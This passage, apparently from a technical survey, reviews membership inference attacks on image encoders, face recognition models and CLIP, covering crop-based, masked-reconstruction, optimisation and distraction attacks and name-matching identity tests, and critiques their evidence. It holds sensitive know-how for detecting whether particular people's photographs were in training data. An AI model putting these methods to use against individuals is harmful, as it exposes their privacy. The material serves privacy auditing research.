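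PartCrop also needs the feature map, which is more access than its "black-box" label suggests. An embedding service like Google's returns only one vector per image.

It is also unclear whether the attack detects how well the crops match the image or how long their vectors are. Its inner products depend on the vectors' lengths and directions, and Sun and colleagues found that length alone can reveal membership in MoCo encoders. If every vector were 5% longer, the variance of the inner products would rise by about 22%, even though the crops would match the image no better. Repeating the attack with vectors scaled to length 1 would separate the two effects.

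The crop-size test supports the idea that fragments reveal more. Against MoCo on CIFAR-100, the attack was 77.2% accurate with the usual crops, but only 55.5% accurate with crops covering at least half the image and 54.6% with crops covering 1% to 3%. The comparison is imperfect because the attack resizes every crop to 16 by 16 pixels, which removes three quarters of the pixels from a crop of a full 32-by-32 image but none from the usual small crops. The number of crops mattered much less, and 32 crops gave 74.9%.

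In an extended version of the paper, *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (2025), Zhu and colleagues attacked larger encoders. PartCrop reached 66.0% on a MoCo encoder trained on ImageNet's standard set of over a million photographs, but only 51.4% on one trained on about 13 million. Gomez measured a similar decline for CLIP. Zhu and colleagues also changed the attack network, which had sometimes failed to learn anything when it was narrower or deeper than the default. The new network learns reliably, but its 66.2% on the ImageNet encoder is hardly better than before.

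### Reconstructing hidden patches

A masked image model has a more direct source of evidence. MAE divides an image into patches and hides most of them, usually 75%. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. If $H$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_j$ the true pixels of patch $j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ the prediction, training reduces the average error

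$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}\|x_j-\hat{x}_j\|^2$$

An overfitted model should reconstruct its training images with a smaller error than other images. The attacker can measure this error by comparing the reconstruction with the original image, so the attack needs neither labels nor captions. However, developers usually release only the encoder, which cannot reconstruct images without a decoder.

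Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, solve this by training a substitute decoder. The attacker starts with a shadow dataset similar to the target's training data and splits it in half. The attacker trains a shadow encoder and decoder on one half, keeps the other half as known non-members, and sets a threshold by comparing reconstruction errors on the two. The attacker then attaches the shadow decoder to the target encoder and trains it a little further on the shadow data, leaving the encoder unchanged. To test an image, the attacker hides some of its patches, reconstructs it and calls it a member if the error is below the threshold.

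The decoder never trains on the target's members, so if the test groups are well matched, any systematic difference in error must come from the target encoder.

Li, He and colleagues assume full access to the encoder, arguing that customers often need the weights to adapt it to their own tasks. Training the decoder requires only the encoder's outputs, but the encoder must accept an image with patches left out and return a separate vector for each visible patch, which ordinary embedding services do not allow. The attacker must also know the share of patches hidden in training (the mask ratio), though developers often publish it. The decoder's design matters less. When the target's decoder had 8 layers, substitutes with 4, 6, 10 or 12 layers still gave 69% to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the encoder. The number of layers mattered most for the largest encoder, where a substitute that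 also had 8 layers reached 88.7%.

The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with members from the training images and non-members from the test images. The reconstruction attack was 68% to 73% accurate on an encoder with 86 million parameters and 83% to 89% accurate on one with 632 million. The best competing attack overall, a classifier trained on the shadow encoder's outputs and internal values, was 55% to 58% accurate on the smaller encoder and 68% to 83% on the larger. On Tiny-ImageNet with the larger encoder, the reconstruction attack was more accurate by less than one point (83.4% against 82.6%).

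Li, He and colleagues also adapted EncoderMI by embedding each image ten times with different patches hidden and measuring how far apart the embeddings were. This gave 50% to 51% accuracy, so hiding patches was not enough to reveal membership. The attack worked when it compared the model's prediction with the missing pixels.

The mask ratio had a large effect on the two CIFAR datasets:

| Share of patches hidden | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
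|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.3% | 53.0% | 74.3% |
| 25% | 52.9% | 54.4% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| 75% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 72.1% |

(Attack accuracy on the 86-million-parameter encoder. The ratio changed in the target's training as well as in the attack.)

Li, He and colleagues conclude that a higher mask ratio generally increases leakage, but Tiny-ImageNet is an exception. They suggest that its images are more complex, so the model generalises less well to new ones. Image size may also explain the exception. They enlarged every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes a CIFAR image seven times as wide and high. Each of MAE's standard 16 by 16 pixel patches therefore covers only about 2.3 by 2.3 original CIFAR pixels, and a model can fill in an isolated gap from the neighbouring patches without having seen the image before. Memory is of little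 help until most patches are missing. Tiny-ImageNet's images were originally twice as wide and high as CIFAR's, so each patch hides about four times as many original pixels.

The attack also depends on long training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 52% after 100 passes through the data to 73% after 500. Li, He and colleagues did not train on ImageNet because of the computation required, so their results do not show how well the attack works on web-scale encoders.

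### Optimising a new image

Random crops and masks are the same for easy and difficult images. *LeakBoost*, by Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), instead builds a new image for each candidate. The attacker starts with random noise $x_g$ and adjusts its pixels until it produces similar internal values to the candidate $x$. The adjustment reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(x_g,x)=\sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell\,\|h_\ell(x_g)-h_\ell(x)\|^2$$

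where $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $\lambda_\ell$ its weight. After 80 to 120 steps, the attacker gives the new image to an existing membership detector in place of the original. Each step requires a pass forward through the model and another backward to compute how the pixels should change, so the attack is white-box.

The detector that benefits is GLiR (Gradient Likelihood Ratio). It computes how the model's weights would change if the model trained on the image, and tests whether that change looks more like a member's or a non-member's. Taub and colleagues compared GLiR on the original images with GLiR on the optimised ones, using four kinds of classifier:

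| Dataset | Classifier | AUC, original | AUC, optimised | TPR at 1% FPR, original | TPR at 1% FPR, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-4 | 0.534 | 0.811 | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 0.578 | 0.885 | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.557 | 0.546 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.584 | 0.530 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-4 | 0.624 | 0.838 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
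| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 0.675 | 0.653 | 1.6% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.637 | 0.591 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The gains on ViT-4 (a small vision transformer) and AlexNet are large, especially at a 1% false-positive rate. On the other two classifiers they are tiny or absent, and the AUC fell in five of the eight cases. The optimised images hardly improved three other detectors, although Taub and colleagues describe the method as "detector-agnostic". They did not compare it with LiRA. The detectors they did include found at most 1.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so the claimed improvement of more than tenfold is relative to a very low baseline.

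Members and non-members both came from CIFAR, so distribution shift should not be a problem. LeakBoost did far better on ViT-4 than on ResNet-18, which is surprising because attacks usually work better on models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ViT-4's accuracy was 72% on training images and 68% on test images, compared with 100% and 89% for ResNet-18. Running LeakBoost on a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members would check for an error in the procedure, since the AUC should then be about 0.5.

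On ViT-4, the signal was strongest after 80 optimisation steps and had almost vanished after 200, so an attacker has to stop at the right point. Taub and colleagues suggest that long optimisation smooths out the differences between members and non-members. They chose the settings for each model using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, which conflicts with their stated assumption that the attacker has no access to individual training examples.

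These results do not apply directly to image search, because all the targets were classifiers. Matching internal values would also work on an encoder, but GLiR needs a loss for a single image. CLIP's loss depends on the captions in the batch, so the attacker would have to choose a substitute loss.

### Adding a distraction

A vision-language model may return only text. An attacker can hide an object in an image and ask such a model what is missing, but the model may guess the object from its surroundings. (Masking objects can also help test whether an image is in a searched database.) In *DistractMIA*, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2026) leave most of the original content in place and insert small patches that show something unrelated. They expect the model's descriptions to stay closer to the original content for a training image than for a new one.

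The attacker asks for five descriptions of the original image and five of the altered one. For each set, the attacker computes the stability $S$, which is the average overlap in vocabulary between pairs of descriptions (the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both). The attacker also computes $M$, the share of descriptions that mention the inserted content. These combine into

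$$G=0.7\,S-0.3\,M$$

and the membership score is $G$ for the altered image minus $G$ for the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two images both start with a stability of 0.50 and no mentions, so $G$ is 0.35. After the insertion, the first has a stability of 0.46 and one mention in five descriptions, which gives a score of −0.09. The second has a stability of 0.40 and three mentions, which gives −0.25. The first image looks more like a member.

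The patches are the same for every image. To choose their content, size and position, the attacker runs an automatic search on 50 known members and 50 known non-members, and favours patches that make the members' descriptions more stable than the non-members'. Testing each candidate set of patches requires 500 descriptions, five per image.

Tang and colleagues tested the attack on three vision-language models with the Flickr and DALL-E parts of VL-MIA, and on a medical model with images from biomedical papers. They also averaged scores over sets of 10 or 30 images that were either all members or all non-members. The AUCs were:

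| Test | Best attack using word probabilities, one image | DistractMIA, one image | DistractMIA, 10 images | DistractMIA, 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 0.629 | 0.675 | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| DALL-E | 0.544 | 0.551 | 0.668 | 0.753 |
| Medical | 0.545 | 0.692 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

(The Flickr and DALL-E figures are averages over the three models.)

KCMP, an earlier attack that hides objects and uses only the model's text output, scored 0.526 on single Flickr images and 0.507 on DALL-E. DistractMIA clearly improves on it for Flickr and slightly for DALL-E.

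The near-perfect scores for sets of images are mostly arithmetic. Averaging $K$ independent scores keeps the gap between the groups and divides the spread by $\sqrt{K}$. If the scores are normally distributed,

$$\text{AUC}_K=\Phi\big(\sqrt{K}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\big)$$

With a starting value of 0.675, this predicts 0.924 for 10 images and 0.994 for 30, close to the reported figures. Averaging amplifies any consistent difference between the groups, whether or not training caused it.

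In both the Flickr and DALL-E tests, members and non-members differ so much that Emelyanov and colleagues separated them almost perfectly without querying a model. Tang and colleagues consider the DALL-E test more reliable because each generated picture imitates the content of a training image, but a generated picture can still differ from a photograph in texture and detail. They also found that the model gave more attention (the weight it assigns to each part of the image) to the inserted patches in non-members. Because that comparison uses the same kinds of mismatched images, it cannot show that training caused the difference. For the medical images, a blind classifier, which does not query the model, would show how much of the score comes from the pictures alone.

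### Random, learned and optimised changes compared

| Attack | How it chooses the change | Access | Model runs per tested image | What the attacker needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartCrop | At random | Feature map | 129 | Known members, or an encoder of the attacker's own |
| Masked reconstruction | At random | Encoder weights | 1 | Similar images, the mask ratio and a trained decoder |
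| DistractMIA | Learned once for all images | Generated text | 10 | 100 labelled images and a search |
| LeakBoost | Optimised for each image | Weights and internal values | 80–120, forward and backward | Labelled images for choosing the settings |

The number of runs is a poor guide to how much time or money an attack takes. PartCrop took 68 milliseconds per image on a mid-sized encoder with one graphics card, while EncoderMI took 108, even though it uses far fewer copies of each image. At PartCrop's speed, 10,000 candidates would take about 11 minutes. DistractMIA would need 100,000 written descriptions for the same candidates, and a commercial service would charge for each. The reconstruction attack takes little compute per image, but the attacker first has to train a shadow encoder and decoder, which would be very expensive at web scale.

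The random methods have the better evidence on image encoders. Both worked in tests with matched groups, though the encoders were mostly small and heavily trained. Reconstruction suits a masked image model with public weights, and PartCrop suits an encoder whose training method is unknown. LeakBoost's results at a 1% false-positive rate show that optimisation can expose members that a detector misses on the original images, but only for two kinds of small classifier. The main results for the other three attacks are accuracies or AUCs, which do not show how many members the attacks would find at a low false-positive rate. DistractMIA needs the least access, but its evidence is the weakest because its two main tests cannot separate the effect of training from differences between the images.

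Optimised changes can also create false evidence of membership. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* shows that changes too small to see can reliably make leading attacks classify non-members as members. A photographer could alter a picture this way before accusing a company of training on it. An auditor should therefore test a copy from a source the photographer does not control, such as a web archive.

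## Distances between images in person and face retrieval

EncoderMI compares altered copies of a single image. With models that recognise people, an attacker can also compare different photographs of the same person. Training uses identity labels to group the embeddings by person. If it groups them more tightly for people in the training set than for other people, the distances between a person's photographs reveal identity-level membership.

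### Angular-margin losses

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed an angular-margin loss that researchers still use widely. During training, a classification layer holds one vector for each person in the training set, which acts as the centre of that person's photographs. For a photograph of person $y$, let $\theta_y$ be the angle between its embedding and that person's centre, and $\theta_j$ the angle to the centre of another person $j$. The loss is

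$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

This loss resembles the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, with people's centres in place of captions and $1/s$ as the temperature. Unlike CLIP's loss, it adds an angular margin $m$ to $\theta_y$, so the photograph is treated as further from its centre than it is. Deng and colleagues set $s$ to 64 and $m$ to 0.5 radians, or about 29°.

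The margin makes training keep pulling photographs towards the right person's centre even when the model already recognises them. For example, a photograph might be 40° from the right centre and 70° from the only other centre nearby. Without the margin, the right person's share of the total score would be practically 100%, and the pull would stop. With it, the loss treats the 40° as about 69°, so the share falls to 80% and the pull continues. CosFace, a similar loss, subtracts a margin from the cosine instead.

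Only people in the training set have a centre. A stranger's photographs cluster because the model has learned in general to recognise when two photographs show the same face. Training also pulls the photographs of each person in the training set directly towards that person's centre, so they should lie closer together than a stranger's.

### How tightly one person's photographs cluster

The simplest measure of this is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a person's photographs. Here are two invented people with three photographs each:

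| Person (invented) | Photos 1 and 2 | Photos 1 and 3 | Photos 2 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

With a similarity cut-off of 0.65, a tester would call A a member and B a non-member. But suppose that two of B's photographs are frontal and the third shows the face in profile. The two frontal photographs have a similarity of 0.74, so a tester who used only those would call B a member too. Low similarity among a person's photographs can mean that the model never trained on that person, or only that the photographs are very different.

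Li and colleagues built their identity-level attack on such clusters. They attacked person re-identification models, which recognise pedestrians across cameras, trained with a triplet loss instead of an angular margin. For each person, the attack computes the average distance between pairs of embeddings and the average distance from each embedding to the person's mean. A small neural network, trained on shadow models, uses these two numbers to predict whether the person was in the training data. Either number alone worked nearly as well as both, as expected, since they measure the same spread.

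The target model was trained on some photographs of 150 people. Li and colleagues tested the attack on other photographs of these members and on photographs of 150 non-members, using two standard pedestrian datasets. On Market-1501, the attack was right 66.9% of the time. It found 50% of members and, as its accuracy implies, wrongly flagged about 17% of non-members. On PRID-2011, it was right 74.3% of the time, finding 86% of members and wrongly flagging about 37% of non-members. Members and non-members came from the same dataset in each test, so the attack probably does detect membership, but its error rates are far too high to justify accusing anyone.

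For comparison, Li and colleagues ran EncoderMI on each of a person's photographs and took a majority vote. The vote was 52% to 53% accurate when the attacker did not know the target's augmentations, and 66% to 70% accurate when the attacker knew them all.

Access to the actual training photographs raised the attack's accuracy greatly on Market-1501, to 91.7%, but only to 78.1% on PRID-2011. The attack also found a larger share of the people with many training photographs. On Market-1501, it found 69% of those with 22 to 63 photographs, but only 36% of those with 11 to 13 and 45% of those with 8 to 10.

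### Distances to other people

Li and colleagues use only distances between photographs of the same person. An angular-margin loss also depends on how far each photograph is from every other person's centre, and those distances may also carry information about membership. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses these distances to test a single image without knowing who is in it.

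The attacker cannot see the centres, because developers discard the classification layer after training. Gao and colleagues replace them with anchors, a set of ordinary pedestrian photographs that the attacker also sends to the model. The attack computes the squared distance between the tested image's embedding and each anchor's embedding. A small network called the anchor selector takes the tested image's embedding and assigns each anchor a weight. The attack multiplies the distances by these weights and passes the results to a second network, which predicts whether the image is a member.

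In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues found that training images were on average further from the anchors than test images were. This fits a loss that pushes different people apart. The attack was more accurate than the alternatives on all six target models:

| Attack | ResNet50, Market | ResNet50, Duke | MobileNetV2, Market | MobileNetV2, Duke | Xception, Market | Xception, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
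| Classifier on the embedding alone | 80.1% | 80.5% | 74.9% | 72.7% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Li's features, two photos per person | 72.4% | 70.8% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| Li's features, all photos | 82.9% | 81.9% | 74.0% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| Distances to anchors | 87.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 82.2% | 90.1% | 91.6% |

(Market is Market-1501, and Duke is DukeMTMC, a set of pedestrian images from Duke University. The figures are accuracies, where guessing gives 50%.)

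The AUC on the first of these models was 0.935. The anchor selector added at most one percentage point with the full set of anchors, but it helped more when anchors were scarce. With the selector, the attack performed about as well using 4% of the images as anchors as with many more.

The attack networks were trained on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members of the target's training set, which an outsider would rarely have. The test also does not show that the attack detects particular images. Both datasets put all of a person's images in either the training set or the test set, so a method that recognised only whether the person was in the training set would have scored just as well. A fairer test would include unused photographs of people in the training set as non-members. Market-1501's test images also include distractors and badly cropped pictures, which Li and colleagues removed.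 Gao and colleagues do not mention removing them, and an attack could score well by learning to recognise them.

Distances between people's embeddings can also reveal which dataset a model was trained on. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 face models, each on a different set of computer-generated faces. For every model and dataset, they took the average embedding of 500 people and measured how similar 500 other people's faces were to it. A low similarity means the model spreads that dataset's faces far apart. For all 11 models, the training dataset had the lowest similarity relative to the others. Each dataset also served as a non-member for the other ten models, so a dataset's peculiar style alone cannot explain the result. The models may still have adapted to the style of their own dataset without memorising anyone in it.

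They also tried to identify the collection of real photographs behind each model's generated faces, and were right for 6 of the 11 models. This is weak evidence, because one collection, FFHQ, was among the sources for 7 of the models, so answering "FFHQ" every time would have done better.

### When the system returns only similarity scores

All these attacks need embeddings, but a face verification system usually takes two photographs and returns only a similarity score. One score is weak evidence of membership because some pairs are easier to match than others. *FaceLeaks* (2020) describes an attack that pools the scores for all 1,225 pairs among 50 photographs of a person. With 200 people in the training set and 200 outside it, the AUC was 0.68, higher than with single pairs.

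Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FACE-AUDITOR*, choose the photographs more carefully. They audit few-shot face recognition models, which identify a new photograph by comparing it with a few enrolled photographs of each authorised user. The auditor submits a probing set of photographs to enrol and query photographs to compare with them. SiameseNet compares two photographs at a time, so the auditor submits pairs in which both are of the target person. ProtoNet and RelationNet compare a query with several enrolled people at once, so the auditor enrols the target person with four others, using five photographs of each, and submits five more photographs of the target as queries. The auditor keeps only the scores between the target's query photographs and their own enrolled photographs.

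Chen and colleagues also measure how similar the photographs are before they enter the model, for example by the cosine similarity of their raw pixels. Any model should give a high score to two frames from the same photo shoot, so a high score is more surprising when the photographs are very different. A neural network learns from a shadow model how to combine the scores with these measurements.

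| Target model | Accuracy | Non-members wrongly flagged | Accuracy with Li's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiameseNet | 94–100% | 0–11% | 58–65% |
| ProtoNet | 66–81% | 21–34% | 50% |
| RelationNet | 74–86% | 12–28% | 50% |

(Ranges over four face datasets. Chen and colleagues re-implemented Li's attack, giving it access to embeddings.)

The reference values raised the AUC substantially for two of the three models. On the smallest dataset, it rose from 0.546 to 0.955 for RelationNet and from 0.583 to 0.898 for ProtoNet. Chen and colleagues do not report a blind baseline that uses only pixel similarity, which would have helped check whether members' and strangers' photographs were equally varied.

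The attack mostly still worked when the shadow model was trained on a different face dataset from the target model. It was less reliable when the two models were of different types. Training the attack on ProtoNet and using it on RelationNet gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94, but the reverse gave about 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing.

These target models were trained on images of only 80 to about 2,500 people, and the image-processing part of each network had only four layers. The SiameseNets, which leaked the most, identified new photographs correctly only 46% to 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that 3,000 people are enough to train a few-shot model, but some datasets released for training face models contain images of millions of people.

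### A study of 180 face models

Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models to find out which training choices determine how much the clusters leak. The training data came from WebFace4M, a collection of about 4 million photographs of 205,990 people. They trained one model for every combination of three network sizes, three angular-margin losses, five numbers of people (1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 or all 205,990) and four training lengths (5, 10, 20 or 40 passes through the data).

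For each person, they computed four statistics:

| Statistic | How it works | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| PairCos | Average cosine similarity over all pairs of the person's photographs | Embeddings |
| vMF κ | Concentration of the embeddings around their average direction | Embeddings |
| PenLogit | Compares each photograph with the average of the person's others, and applies the loss's margin and scale | Embeddings, $s$ and $m$ |
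| ProtoCE | Imitates the whole training loss, using average embeddings as the centres of everyone in the test | Embeddings, $s$ and $m$ |

The second statistic comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the part of a bell curve for directions. If $\bar R$ is the length of the average of a person's embeddings, each of length 1, and $d$ is the number of dimensions (512 here), then

$$\hat\kappa=\frac{\bar R\,(d-\bar R^2)}{1-\bar R^2}$$

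When the embeddings all point the same way, $\bar R$ is close to 1 and $\hat\kappa$ is very large.

Most of the benchmarks in the study compare WebFace4M members with strangers from other collections. The most informative test draws both groups from WebFace4M. For each model, Öztürk and Marcel took up to 2,500 people from its training set and 2,500 whom they had randomly left out. (The models trained on everyone had to sit this test out.) After 40 passes, the AUCs were:

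| People in the training set | Best single statistic | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

(Ranges over the nine combinations of network and loss.)

The models that leaked membership almost perfectly were also poor at recognising faces. On AgeDB-30, which pairs photographs taken up to decades apart, models trained on 1,000 people had an error rate of 26% to 28%, compared with about 3% for those trained on 100,000. The better models leak less, but the leakage is still clear. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a test with an AUC of 0.80 catches about 13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 candidates of whom 100 were members, it would flag about 13 members and 99 non-members.

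Longer training increased the leakage. Training for 40 passes instead of 5 raised the average AUC of PairCos by 0.38 with 10,000 people and by 0.16 with 100,000. With 1,000 people, the average AUC was already near 1 after 10 passes.

Öztürk and Marcel conclude that network size and the choice of loss contribute far less. This is true across the whole grid, but network size matters for the models closest to practical use. With 100,000 people and 40 passes, moving from the smallest network to the largest raised the best single AUC from about 0.65 to 0.72, and the combined AUC from 0.69 to 0.79. The choice of loss changed the AUC by at most 0.03.

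The test favours the attacker in two ways. The neural network that produces the combined score was trained on labelled members and non-members of the same target. Öztürk and Marcel also split WebFace4M by person and describe no held-back photographs of members, so the test appears to use the same photographs of members that the models were trained on. Li and colleagues' results on Market-1501 suggest that new photographs of members could give a much weaker signal.

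### Pose, quality and the number of photographs

Öztürk and Marcel used two benchmarks of the same 500 people to measure how much a mismatch in pose can inflate the AUC. One benchmark has only frontal photographs, and the other also includes profiles. Profile views spread out a person's embeddings, which makes strangers look even less like members.

To compare this effect with that of training, they converted AUCs to a scale on which equal shifts in the scores count equally, then added the effect of pose to a starting AUC of 0.71 for models trained on 100,000 people. Pose alone added 0.26, so an attack with a true AUC of 0.71 would appear to have one of about 0.97. Poor image quality added 0.22. Training accounted for 0.21, the amount by which 0.71 exceeds the chance level of 0.5, or 0.18 if calculated from 0.68, the average AUC of the best single statistics in the same-source test.

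A mismatch can also reverse the signal. In *ArcFace*, Deng and colleagues report that photographs in the training set were on average 38° from their person's mean embedding, compared with 28° in LFW, a benchmark of people the model had not trained on. A tester who treated smaller distances as evidence of membership would have mistaken the people in LFW for members. The study of 180 models may show the same reversal. For one ArcFace model, the AUC of PairCos on LFW fell from 0.99 with 1,000 training identities to 0.56 with 50,000, then rose to 0.77 when the model trained on everyone. Öztürk and Marcel orient every AUC so that it exceeds 0.5, so this rise could reflect a reversed signal rather than a recovering one.

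The number of photographs per person could explain part of this. If a person has $k$ photographs with an average pairwise similarity of $\bar c$, then

$$\bar R^2=\frac{1+(k-1)\,\bar c}{k}$$

This gives 0.82 for the invented A and 0.73 for the invented B. PairCos and κ therefore rank people identically when everyone has the same number of photographs. When the numbers differ, κ makes people with few photographs look more tightly clustered, because each photograph is a large part of the average that includes it. At an average similarity of 0.6, κ is about 2,290 for someone with two photographs and 1,060 for someone with twenty.

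The angle between a photograph's embedding and the person's mean embedding is also biased, because it grows with the number of photographs. If the photographs of a person have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to each other, the angle is about 27° with two photographs and 39° with fifty. LFW has on average 2.3 photographs per person and the ArcFace training set about 50, so this bias alone could produce a gap like the one Deng and colleagues found. Öztürk and Marcel acknowledge that they did not control for the number of photographs. An auditor should use the same number of photographs for each person, taken in similar conditions.

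Among the strangers, three of the statistics also differed slightly between ethnic groups, and ProtoCE differed moderately. A single cut-off could therefore produce more false accusations on behalf of one group than another.

### Why face models might leak more than CLIP

A simple similarity threshold had an AUC of only 0.511 on Gomez's CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs, whereas a face model trained on 100,000 people still gave AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Several features of face training could explain the difference, but nobody has tested them against each other.

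One possible explanation is that a tester has several photographs, and averaging over pairs reduces the noise from any one of them, as averaging over many images did for DistractMIA. The identity label may also matter. An ArcFace model keeps a centre for each person throughout training and pulls every photograph of that person towards it, while CLIP has no permanent centre for a caption. A third possibility is repeated exposure. WebFace4M has about 19 photographs per person, so over 40 passes a model pulls photographs towards each centre nearly 780 times, compared with 32 updates for a CLIP pair. Li and colleagues found that people with many training photographs are generally easier to detect, which fits this explanation, but those people may also differ in other ways.

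Fewer high scores also count as errors when an attack tests for a person rather than a particular image. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that attacks detect memorised groups of similar items rather than individual items, because non-members close to a member in the embedding space get similar scores. If such a non-member shows the same person as the member, its high score is an error only in a test for that particular image.

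However, the difference may be mostly due to scale. A training set of 100,000 people contains only about 2 million photographs. Gomez's CLIP model trained on 4 million pairs had an AUC of 0.941, so at a similar size CLIP leaked more than these face models. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they provide no evidence that scale affects face models differently.

The trend within the face study supports the same conclusion. Converting the average AUCs of the best single statistics into gaps, as for CLIP, gives 1.31 standard deviations at 50,000 people and 0.67 at 100,000, so the gap roughly halved when the number of people doubled. If that continued, the AUC would be about 0.52 at a million people. This is a guess from two points, and the gap shrank more slowly between 10,000 and 50,000. Training models on the same number of photographs, divided among few people or many, would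 help separate the effect of repeated exposure from that of dataset size.

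## Testing whether CLIP remembers named people and particular objects

CLIP lacks the identity labels that face models learn from, but many web captions name the person pictured, and a name that recurs across captions can work much like a label. Some tests therefore look for a specific association, such as the link between a name and a face, instead of a generally high similarity score. These tests can find clear traces of some people and pictures even at scales where the average similarity gap between members and non-members is close to zero.

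### Picking a name from a list

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced the identity inference attack. The attacker needs several photographs of a person (any will do), the person's name and a way to get image–text similarities from the model.

The attacker draws up a list of about 1,000 names that includes the real one, and 21 text templates such as "a photo of X" and "X at a gala". For each photograph $x_m$ and template $p_n$, the attacker finds the name with the highest similarity:

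$$\hat z_{m,n}=\arg\max_{z}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x_m),\,f_{\text{txt}}(p_n(z))\big)$$

Here $p_n(z)$ is the template with the name $z$ filled in. For each template, the attacker takes the name that won most often across the photographs. For example, if there are five photographs and the real name wins twice while three wrong names win once each, the real name wins that template. If the real name wins at least one of the 21 templates, the attacker calls the person a member, meaning that the training set contained photographs of the person with their name in the caption.

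The attack compares how well different names match the same photograph, so a photograph that matches all texts poorly is less of a problem than it would be with a fixed similarity threshold.

The best evidence comes from experiments with CC3M, a dataset whose creators had replaced names in the captions with general terms such as "actor". Hintersdorf and colleagues used face recognition to choose 200 celebrities who hardly appeared in its 2.8 million pictures. They added captioned photographs of 100 of them, left out the other 100, and trained 18 CLIP models with between 1 and 75 photographs per added person. When the model had trained on 75 photographs of each added person and the attack used 30 photographs per person, the attack identified over 95% of members (the people added) and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of non-members. At those rates, in a group of 10,000 people that included 100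 members, the attack would correctly flag about 95 members and wrongly flag up to 178 non-members.

The researchers also attacked three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The attack identified over 69% of members and flagged no non-members, but only eight non-members were tested. An attack that wrongly flags 31% of non-members would still flag none of the eight about one time in twenty. Non-members were hard to find because LAION's captions included the names of all 507 celebrities on the main list and 10 of the 18 European actors whom the researchers had picked as unlikely to appear.

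People with more training photographs were easier to detect:

| Model | Photographs of each person in training | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CC3M | 1 | 24.9% |
| ViT-B/32, CC3M | 10 | about two thirds |
| ViT-B/32, CC3M | 75 | over 95% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 25–50 | about 60% |

(All with 30 attack photographs.)

In the first row, a single captioned photograph was enough to expose a quarter of the people. However, that model went through its data 50 times, and Gomez found that CLIP models trained on only a few million pairs leak a lot of membership information in any case. The LAION result is more relevant to commercial models, although its false-positive rate is very uncertain.

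### Famous people and guessable names

Any large CLIP model is likely to recognise a film star who appears in thousands of captioned pictures, but that is weak evidence about the risk to anyone else. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore used only people who appeared fewer than 300 times in LAION. In the CC3M experiment, both members and non-members were celebrities and the models started from random weights, so a model could not have learned the members' names from their fame alone.

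A model might also pick the right name from a person's general appearance. A face suggests a gender and perhaps an age or ethnic background, which rules out many of the names. The 100 celebrities left out of training are a check on this, because many of them would have been false positives if names were easy to infer this way.

Hintersdorf and colleagues put the chance of guessing the right name for *k* photographs at $(1/1000)^k$. This assumes independent guesses, but a model may predict the same wrong name for every photograph of a person. A more cautious estimate assumes that each of the 21 templates produces one name for all photographs of a person. If every name is equally likely, the right one is among those 21 at most 2.1% of the time, or 4.2% if the face rules out half the list by gender. The measured rate is below both limits.

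The names on the list must also suit the person, because a Turkish name among hundreds of common American ones could be easy to guess from a photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using culturally similar names, but they built their own list from common US first names and surnames.

These controls do not rule out that a model may match a member's name to any portrait simply because the name is familiar. In the CC3M experiment, members' names appeared in training captions beside portraits, whereas the randomly combined names generally did not. If familiarity explains the matches, the attack would still separate members from non-members in that experiment, but it could wrongly flag someone who shares a name with a person in the training data. Testing the same list of names on photographs of other people would show whether the model also chooses the member's name for them.

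### Searching with the name alone

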